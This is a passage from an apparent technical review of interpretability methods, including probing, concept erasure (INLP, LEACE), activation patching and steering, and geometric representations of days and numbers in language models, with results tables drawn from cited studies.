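On Parity, this reverses the earlier conclusion. The models lose most of their ability to do the task, while intervening on random subspaces has almost no effect. The small networks behaved similarly on Parity and S₃. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces.

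The Dyck-2 figures for Pythia are harder to interpret because the limit of 256 directions is a third of the stream's width, and removing that many random directions already causes a drop of 0.418. The problem is worse in the small networks, where the removal reached its limit of 100 directions in a stream of 128. In the small transformer, the drop was 0.932 after removing the probe directions and 0.586 after removing 100 random ones. Jiang therefore also compares the small networks after 32 removals each. The transformer's drop is then 0.829, against 0.038 for random directions. The LSTM's gap is less convincing, at 0.571 against 0.281.

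The probe must also read the same vector that the hook edits. A Mamba block's code returns the block's output and the stream from before the block separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. Saving only the earlier stream gives a vector that differs from this sum by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. For Pythia, the standard software's list of saved states ends with a normalised vector instead of the last block's raw output. A researcher who fits a probe on one vector and edits the other would get no error message. Jiang does all fitting and editing on the stream immediately after each block, before any final normalisation.

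These results have two main weaknesses. Erasure was usually incomplete in the pretrained models, where the refitted probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. The results also varied widely between runs (± 0.35 for Pythia).

Jiang treats the pretrained drops as lower bounds on the drop that complete erasure would cause. That holds only if the drops come from losing the target information, and INLP may remove other useful information too. The random subspaces match the number of directions removed, but not how much the activations vary along them. For single directions, Jiang ran a control matched on variance, and the drop was at most 0.004. An equivalent control for whole subspaces would make the Parity result more convincing.

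### Erasing a property with fewer directions

Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of directions INLP removes. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), earlier studies found that INLP removes information beyond its target. Mean projection, a simpler alternative, deletes only the directions between class averages. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

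In *LEACE* (2023), the source of the erasure formula described earlier, Belrose and colleagues explain why so few directions are enough. They prove that, under convex losses such as the one used in logistic regression, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Erasing a yes-or-no property such as parity therefore requires removing only the direction between the two class averages. The 140 and 255 directions in Jiang's results don't mean that the models spread parity over that many dimensions. INLP removes the weights of successive classifiers, which can point well away from the difference of means, so each round may remove only part of the signal.

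Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The effect on word prediction was largest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 after subtracting the loss caused by removing random directions, so INLP's peak at layer 6 may partly reflect general damage.

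Because LEACE changes the activations so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer, fitting each erasure on activations that earlier erasures had already changed. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised Pythia-160M's prediction error from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte of text, while random erasure raised it only to 0.99. But predicting tokens from their overall frequency, without any context, gives an error of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still match that, so some of the damage must have another cause. The three LLaMA models tested stayed well below their frequency baseline, with errors of 1.73 to 1.96 compared with 2.90.

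### When the probe fails and the model doesn't

Even a linear classifier can sometimes recover the information when the classes have equal averages. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so LEACE makes no change and logistic regression can't use the coordinate to lower its loss. But a rule that assigns values below −0.5 to the second class and all others to the first is right on 95% of inputs if the classes are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about scores that rank inputs, which can still separate two groups with equal averages.

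This may help explain a puzzling result in Jiang's study. In one training run of the four-layer Mamba on Parity, removing 23 directions brought a refitted probe's accuracy down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network's accuracy didn't fall at all. The directions were removed at the last layer, so only the final normalisation and the output layer should come afterwards, and an output layer is itself close to a linear classifier. If the network still gave the right answers, the edited stream must have separated odd from even in some form that the logistic probe missed. A lopsided distribution like the one above would allow that, as would the normalisation, which can make the output layer's threshold depend on the length of the activation. The result therefore doesn't establish that the network could do without a linearly readable parity at that layer.

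Information can also survive in a form that no linear classifier can read. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In Jiang's small networks, nonlinear probes were at most 0.75 percentage points better than linear ones at the main layers. But those probes ran on unedited activations, where the information was still linearly readable, so the comparison doesn't show what remains after erasure.

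### Replacing a whole position

Jiang also patched Mamba-130M, using pairs of inputs with different correct answers at a chosen position. At the second-to-last layer, copying the clean run's residual stream at that position into the corrupted run recovered 97.5% of the gap in the clean answer's logit on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck-2. At the last layer, removing the probe's direction lowered relative accuracy by only 0.02% on Parity and 0.67% on Dyck-2.

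The two experiments are consistent because the patch replaces every copy of the information at that position, with only one block still to run, whereas the ablation removes one direction and leaves the other copies intact. On Dyck-2, the same kind of ablation lowered performance by 46% when applied four layers before the end, even though the probe was most accurate at the last layer. The probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the layer where removing its direction would do the most damage.

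*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the same combination for a truth probe. After removing the probe's direction, a new probe could still read the information perfectly from the rest of the stream, and replacing the whole stream flipped the model's answer every time. The paper describes the ablation as "uninterpretable rather than negative".

### Features the probe reads and features that drive behaviour

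Even when removing a probe's direction changes a model's behaviour, the features most closely aligned with that direction may not cause the change. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to decompose the direction of an established truth probe at layer 20.

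They ranked the features once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and once by the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False), which estimates how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, although chance would give between two and three. They then removed sets of 16 features and recorded how often the answer flipped and how much the probe's reading changed.

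| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the most aligned features changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing the shared ones but flipped half as many answers. Edit size doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped, since removing the aligned set took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set.

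The paper's title is broader than this result. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so what the probe decodes does affect the output. Choosing features by alignment alone failed, but when Tiwari and colleagues also considered how active the features were, 16 features had almost the full effect of the direction. These results come from one layer of one model.

Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest either. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The edit seems to have removed evidence for answering "True", whether or not the statement was true. Roughly 82% of answers stayed the same after the whole direction was removed, but this doesn't show that the model reached them without information about truth. To support that claim, the researchers would first need to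 show that a refitted probe fails on the edited activations.

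## Testing whether the model uses a represented value

Suppose a researcher believes that an activation represents "Monday" and that later layers use this value to compute the answer. An edit that changes the answer doesn't confirm this, because it may only have made a particular word more likely. A stronger test is to make the same edit on several questions that use the value differently. If the edit changes Monday to Wednesday, the answer to "two days later" should become Friday, and the answer to "three days later" should become Saturday. An edit that only made the word "Friday" more likely would give the expected answer to the first question but not the second.

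Many studies test only whether an edit changes the model's answer. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, removed the part of each image activation along a direction for one colour and added the same amount along a direction for another. After such an edit, a model described a red rose as blue. They use the success rate of these edits to judge whether a direction matters to the model's computation. To test whether the model treats the rose's colour as blue, one could also ask it what colour results from mixing the rose's colour with yellow. If it does, the edit should change the answer from orange to green.

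### Writing a hidden state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve built a task for this kind of test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. The visible part of the state is one of four cells in a two-by-two grid, and the order of the moves doesn't affect it. The rest is a hidden bit that does depend on order. Move Q followed by move T leads to the same cell as T followed by Q, but with the opposite hidden bit. The researchers used two sets of rules for updating this bit, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈.

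In the main test, the prompt included the correct states up to some point. The researchers then edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token that gives the current hidden bit. If s is the current state and s̃ is the state with the same cell but the opposite bit, the edit is

h′ = h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the mean activation in state s, and P projects onto a 16-dimensional subspace built from differences between these means. The edit doesn't change the token in the text. It adds the same vector to the activation for every input in state s, so it shifts their mean but keeps the differences between them.

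If the model computes from the edited value, its next hidden bit should be the result of applying the next move to s̃. This happened on 80% of new examples in Q₈ and 91% in D₈, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in a random subspace or outside the chosen one. Replacing the whole activation with the mean for s̃ worked no better. The edit needed only one dimension in Q₈ and two in D₈, rather than sixteen.

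### Ruling out a fixed or copied answer

The edit could still work simply by always favouring one of the two possible bits. In the move-swap test, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move to one that should give the opposite result. A vector that always favours the same bit would fail on one of the two moves. The model's answer matched the given move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. With only two possible bits, it therefore matched the given move about 79% and 84% of the time.

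The edit might instead copy in an answer that another run has already computed. The prompt lists all the moves before the states begin, so the activation for one state might already contain the next state. To test this, the researchers took the value from a run that was in state s̃ but whose next hidden bit was the opposite of the one required by the edited prompt. The model followed the move in the edited prompt 80% of the time in Q₈ and 90% in D₈, and otherwise gave the other run's next bit.

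Under both sets of rules, flipping the current hidden bit flips the next one whatever the move, so the results can't distinguish a model that applies the move to the edited bit from one that computes the original next bit and then flips it. Either way, later computation combines the edited bit with the move, which wouldn't happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

Mistral-7B gave stronger results after the same training, with agreement of 93% and 94% and gaps of 84 to 89 points on the two follow-up tests. The original Qwen model and a version trained only on final answers stayed at chance (50%). They probably weren't tracking the state through the trace, because agreement would have been near zero if they had predicted the next state correctly and ignored the edit. Their results therefore don't show that they stored the bit without using it.

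The researchers also let the trained Qwen model write its own trace and edited it partway through, keeping only the runs that were correct up to that point. The next state followed the edit in 66% of cases in Q₈ and 90% in D₈. The Q₈ result missed the 70% threshold they had set in advance. The final answers matched the edited state in 72% of cases in Q₈ and 85% in D₈. The later steps add little evidence about the edit, because by then the model has written the changed state into its own text and can continue from there.

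A value that takes up only one or two dimensions can still reach later computation by several routes. In Q₈, blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, but in D₈ the most important connection accounted for 24%, and a fixed set of four for 69%.

### Function vectors

A function vector is a steering vector built from the outputs of attention heads that help a model recognise a task from examples. Shih and colleagues first made one for the Q₈ task. It produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% achieved by editing the hidden bit. But it changed the residual stream about 2.2 times as much as that edit did, and only 6–13% of its squared length was in the 16-dimensional subspace. Later layers might still convert one kind of change into the other.

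The researchers then studied ordinary language tasks, such as English-to-Spanish translation. A correct translation prompt contains ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new word. A shuffled prompt pairs the same words wrongly. They found the heads whose average outputs on correct prompts best restored the right answer in shuffled ones. The function vector combines those average outputs.

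If adding this vector recreates the state the model reaches on a correct prompt, two other edits should also work: copying the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer, and shrinking the vector to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts. The researchers tested both on 64 new prompts per model. Qwen2.5-7B converted verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated words. They edited the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt, after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama.

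The score is how much an edit raises the right answer's log-probability relative to a wrong answer's. The table shows it as a percentage of the increase from copying the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer. That reference edit is guaranteed to succeed because it includes the last layer.

| Edit | Qwen, verb tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct activation at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
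| Correct activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the function vector's length | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural difference from other prompts, at the same length | 61% | 9% |
| Another task's function vector, at the same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, at the same length | 18% | −32% |

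The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. They changed the answer without recreating the natural activation at that layer. In Llama, the task's own vector was the only one of that length with a large effect. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well, including a vector for a different task, so the original vector's success there is weak evidence of what it represents.

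The one-layer copy may have failed because it was made at layer 7 or 8, before the heads that supplied the function vectors, which are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. At that point, the last token of the correct prompt hasn't received those heads' output. The earlier tokens also still come from the shuffled prompt, so the heads will read the wrong examples. A copy made after the heads have written their output might work much better.

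The researchers also tested whether the model converts the added vector into its own task state. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, which leaves only the changes it caused in the layers between. The task-specific effect disappeared in all 14 cases unless they subtracted the vector at layer 22 or later in Qwen or layer 18 or later in Llama. In another test, they changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. Unedited Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of pairs and unedited Llama on 70%, but the vector's effect didn't switch to the new label.

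Shih and colleagues point out that they studied one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. The two columns of the table differ in model, task, layer and strength, so the contrast may not reflect a general difference between Qwen and Llama. The edits covered only the last token, so the experiments don't show whether the natural task state is stored at other positions or spread over several layers.

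Some evidence suggests that this kind of spreading matters. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) saved activations from the last token of an instruction, such as one asking whether an animal can fly. They inserted these into a run where a filler token replaced the instruction. In OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, patching two layers together often boosted the right answer by more than the combined effects of patching each layer separately. A one-layer patch can therefore understate how much an activation matters. But their statistical test used the ten best-performing combinations for each task, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is among all pairs of layers.

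### Writing a point on a circle

A hypothesis about the shape of a representation predicts where the activation for each value should be. The experimenter can calculate that point and set the activation to it, without copying anything from another run.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, did this for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. One prompt was "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They took the activations at the day's token, kept the five directions along which they varied most (the first five principal components), and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. If the days are numbered and k is the number of a day, its point on the circle is

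c(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Let M be the fitted map from an activation to its two circle coordinates, M⁺ the map back, and h̄ the average activation over the task's prompts. To write day k, they used

h′ = h̄ + M⁺[c(k) − Mh̄]

The edit sets the activation's two coordinates on the circle to c(k) and sets everything else to its average (mean ablation). The new day's position comes entirely from the formula.

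The baselines were copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new day, copying only its first five principal components, and replacing the activation with the average. In early layers, writing a point on the circle shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation, and usually more than copying the five components. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit for the original answer was on average 2.58 below the logit for the new one. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

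The comparison with the five components isn't quite fair. The circle lies within those five dimensions, so copying them also copies the day's position on the circle. But copying them leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other information about the old day, whereas the circle edit replaces the rest with its average. Some of the circle's advantage probably comes from removing that information.

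Success at seven points also doesn't show that the circular shape matters, because the same edit would work if the model responded to seven separate spots in a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore wrote points from across the plane into Mistral's layer 5 activations, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if later layers read the day from its direction around the circle.

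They also found a weekday plane without using labels, by grouping sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions. A circle fitted in this plane at layer 8 was slightly less effective at that layer, with a difference of −2.01. But it kept its effect at layer 6 (−2.32), where the circle fitted to the layer 8 principal components lost its effect (0.03).

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested a more complicated shape in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They proposed that the activation for a number a combines a straight line with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

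helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

The matrix C converts these nine terms into an activation. Only eight affect the result, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even.

To test the fit, they ran a prompt with a different first number, a′ + b. They replaced the whole activation at a′ with the fitted vector for a, so any information outside the fit was lost, and measured how much the logit for a + b increased. Because b varied across prompts, a vector that always favoured the same answer would not have scored well.

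They compared the helix with the full activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest increase at any layer for the full activation, and each alternative's largest increase as a percentage of that.

| Task | Full activation (logits) | Principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
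| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder when a is divided by 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 37% for the polynomial. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

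The helix did worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models use the helix for addition but may use additional structure for other operations. They also propose that the model adds two numbers by combining their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. Writing a helix for a + b at the last token produced much of the expected effect, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles.

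### Following a curve between values

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether points between known values also affect the model's output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four months after January?". At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve from one answer to another. As a baseline, they used 50 points on the straight line between the same two averages.

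When the researchers moved the activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and then Wednesday became the most probable answers. When they moved it along the straight line, probability tended to jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle it sometimes went to unrelated words. To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the unedited model's probabilities and added up how far the edited model's probabilities deviated from it.

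They also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the output follow the second curve, then measured how closely the resulting path matched the fitted curve in activation space, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Straying, curve | Straying, straight line | Match, path found by search | Match, straight line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
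| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far on the straight line as on the curve. But the researchers fitted the curve to the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it passes through or close to them. If each average produces its own day, the days will appear in order whatever the shape of the path between them. A path of short straight segments joining neighbouring days would be a better baseline for testing whether the curvature matters. The search in the reverse direction is less open to this objection, although its match for ages was only moderate.

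Layer 28 is also near the end of the network, where the model has already worked out its answer. The experiment therefore tests how the model converts an activation into probabilities for the next token. It doesn't show that the model uses the curve to do the calculation.

### Moving a sum between tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies the calculation itself in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model might rotate half a turn around a circle of twelve months, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer, but only the second has 14 as an intermediate value.

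They used distributed alignment search, the method described earlier for learning a subspace, separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swaps of the starting month at the last token worked almost perfectly. Right after that block, their accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points and swaps of the final answer started to work, so the block evidently combines the two inputs.

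The researchers then copied the subspace from an addition prompt into a calendar prompt. The sum in "6+8=" is 14, which is two more than 12, so copying its value should make any month question produce "February", the second month. On month questions, the edited model gave the expected answer about as often as the unedited model answers correctly. Accuracy was at least 40% on all three calendar and clock tasks.

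The reverse swap tests the hypothesis more directly. Copying the value from the August question into an addition prompt should make the model answer "14", not "February". Across month prompts, the edited model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. The copied value also differed between 3 and 15, whereas a copied answer would have been the same for both, since both correspond to March.

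When the model got a month question wrong, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. For example, it failed to name the month twenty months after October, but after the swap it could give the sum, 30. The swap recovered the correct sum on 63% of such questions.

Feucht and colleagues also wrote calculated values into the model's activations. They trained linear probes on addition prompts to read the sine and cosine of the sum for several repeating periods, including 2, 5 and 10. On a calendar prompt, they then changed the layer 18 activation only along the probes' directions, to match a chosen sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering towards each target generally shifted probability to the corresponding answer on all the tasks, even though the probes' training data included no calendar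 prompts.

These edits used a strength of 10, which Feucht and colleagues interpret as a sign that the features alone may not fully override later computation. The formula may also contribute. To write a sine of t for one period, it adds

(10 × r × t − current reading) × w/|w|

where w is the probe's weight vector, |w| is its length, and r is the circle's radius in the original run. Moving a distance x along w/|w| changes the probe's reading by x|w|, not by x. If |w| is 0.2, for example, adding 1 unit changes the reading by only 0.2. A strength of 10 therefore doesn't necessarily make the circle ten times its normal size.

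They could not reliably find circles of weekdays, months and hours at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. They searched only the first five principal components, so a weaker circle might exist earlier. But together with the swaps, this suggests that the circle at layer 28 is a format for the answer and is not used to calculate it. Later layers can still read the day from its angle on the separate circle at the day's own token, then do the arithmetic with ordinary numbers.

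### Binding vectors

Some hypotheses involve a value that can't be measured directly. Suppose a prompt reads "Anne has the key. Tom has the map." To answer "What does Anne have?", a model has to keep track of which object belongs to which person. It might do so by adding a tag to each activation:

activation at a name = name vector + tag for that pair

The key would have a tag matching Anne's, and the map would have one matching Tom's. Feng and Steinhardt used edits based on mean differences to study how language models bind entities in this way.

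We can't recover the tags themselves from the activations, because adding any constant to both tags and subtracting it from every name's contribution leaves the activations unchanged. Suppose that, along some direction, Anne's name contributes 3 and Tom's contributes 5, while the tags for the first and second pairs contribute 1 and 4. The activations are then 4 for Anne in the first pair and 9 for Tom in the second. Name contributions of 2 and 4 with tags of 2 and 5 would give the same activations.

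The difference between the tags doesn't depend on that constant. If each name appears equally often in both sentences, the average activation is (3 + 5)/2 + 1 = 5 in the first and (3 + 5)/2 + 4 = 8 in the second. Subtracting the averages cancels the names' contribution and leaves the difference between the tags, 3. The experimenter can then exchange the tags without knowing their values, by adding 3 to Anne's activation and subtracting 3 from Tom's.

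If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer that Anne has the map. The vector comes from averages over many prompts and contains no information about maps, so the same edit should give Anne whatever object Tom has in any prompt. Like editing the hidden bit and checking whether the move changes, this tests whether the model uses the represented value. The averages also include any other difference between first and second sentences, such as position in the text, so the experimenter needs to check that the edit swaps the owners without disturbing answers that depend on word order.

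### Different explanations for the same success

Even a reliable edit may not identify a unique representation, because a steering vector keeps the same effect if we add a part that later computation ignores. Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath, cited by Shih and colleagues, find that steering vectors with the same effect on behaviour need not correspond to one internal representation. In the Qwen results above, for example, several differently constructed vectors had similar effects.

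Testing more operations can separate some of these vectors. Two of them might both make the model treat "Monday" as "Wednesday" when the question asks for the next day, but only one might do so when it asks for the number of letters in the day's name. If two vectors have the same effect under every operation, the experimenter can't distinguish them by the model's output and would have to compare them with the model's natural activations.

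A search that learns how to read and write a variable raises a more serious problem. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, but one could use any reversible function, even a highly nonlinear one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite a warning by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that this kind of causal analysis can mislead without strong assumptions about how models encode features.

A small example shows what can go wrong. A network receives two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. At one layer its activation is a single number, and the rest of the network outputs 1 if that number is above 1.5.

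| a | b | Activation | Output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 1 |

The network has already compared the bits by this layer, and the remaining computation doesn't use a as a separate value. But an unrestricted map can use the table to convert each activation into its two bits. To replace a = 0 with a = 1 in the first row, the map looks up the activation for (1, 0), which is 2.1, and the network outputs 1 as predicted. Every possible swap succeeds, giving an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, because the map chooses an activation that already contains the right answer.

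With a linear map, the only possible swap here replaces the whole number. Copying the activation from the second row into the first gives 1.1 and an output of 0, but the hypothesis predicts 1. The linear search therefore correctly rejects the claim that later computation uses a. However, a linear search could also miss a variable that the network does use in a nonlinear form.

Another safeguard is to test the map on a prediction that was not used to fit it. Feucht and colleagues learned the subspaces for months and addition separately, so neither subspace was optimized to make a swap from a month question produce the number 14.
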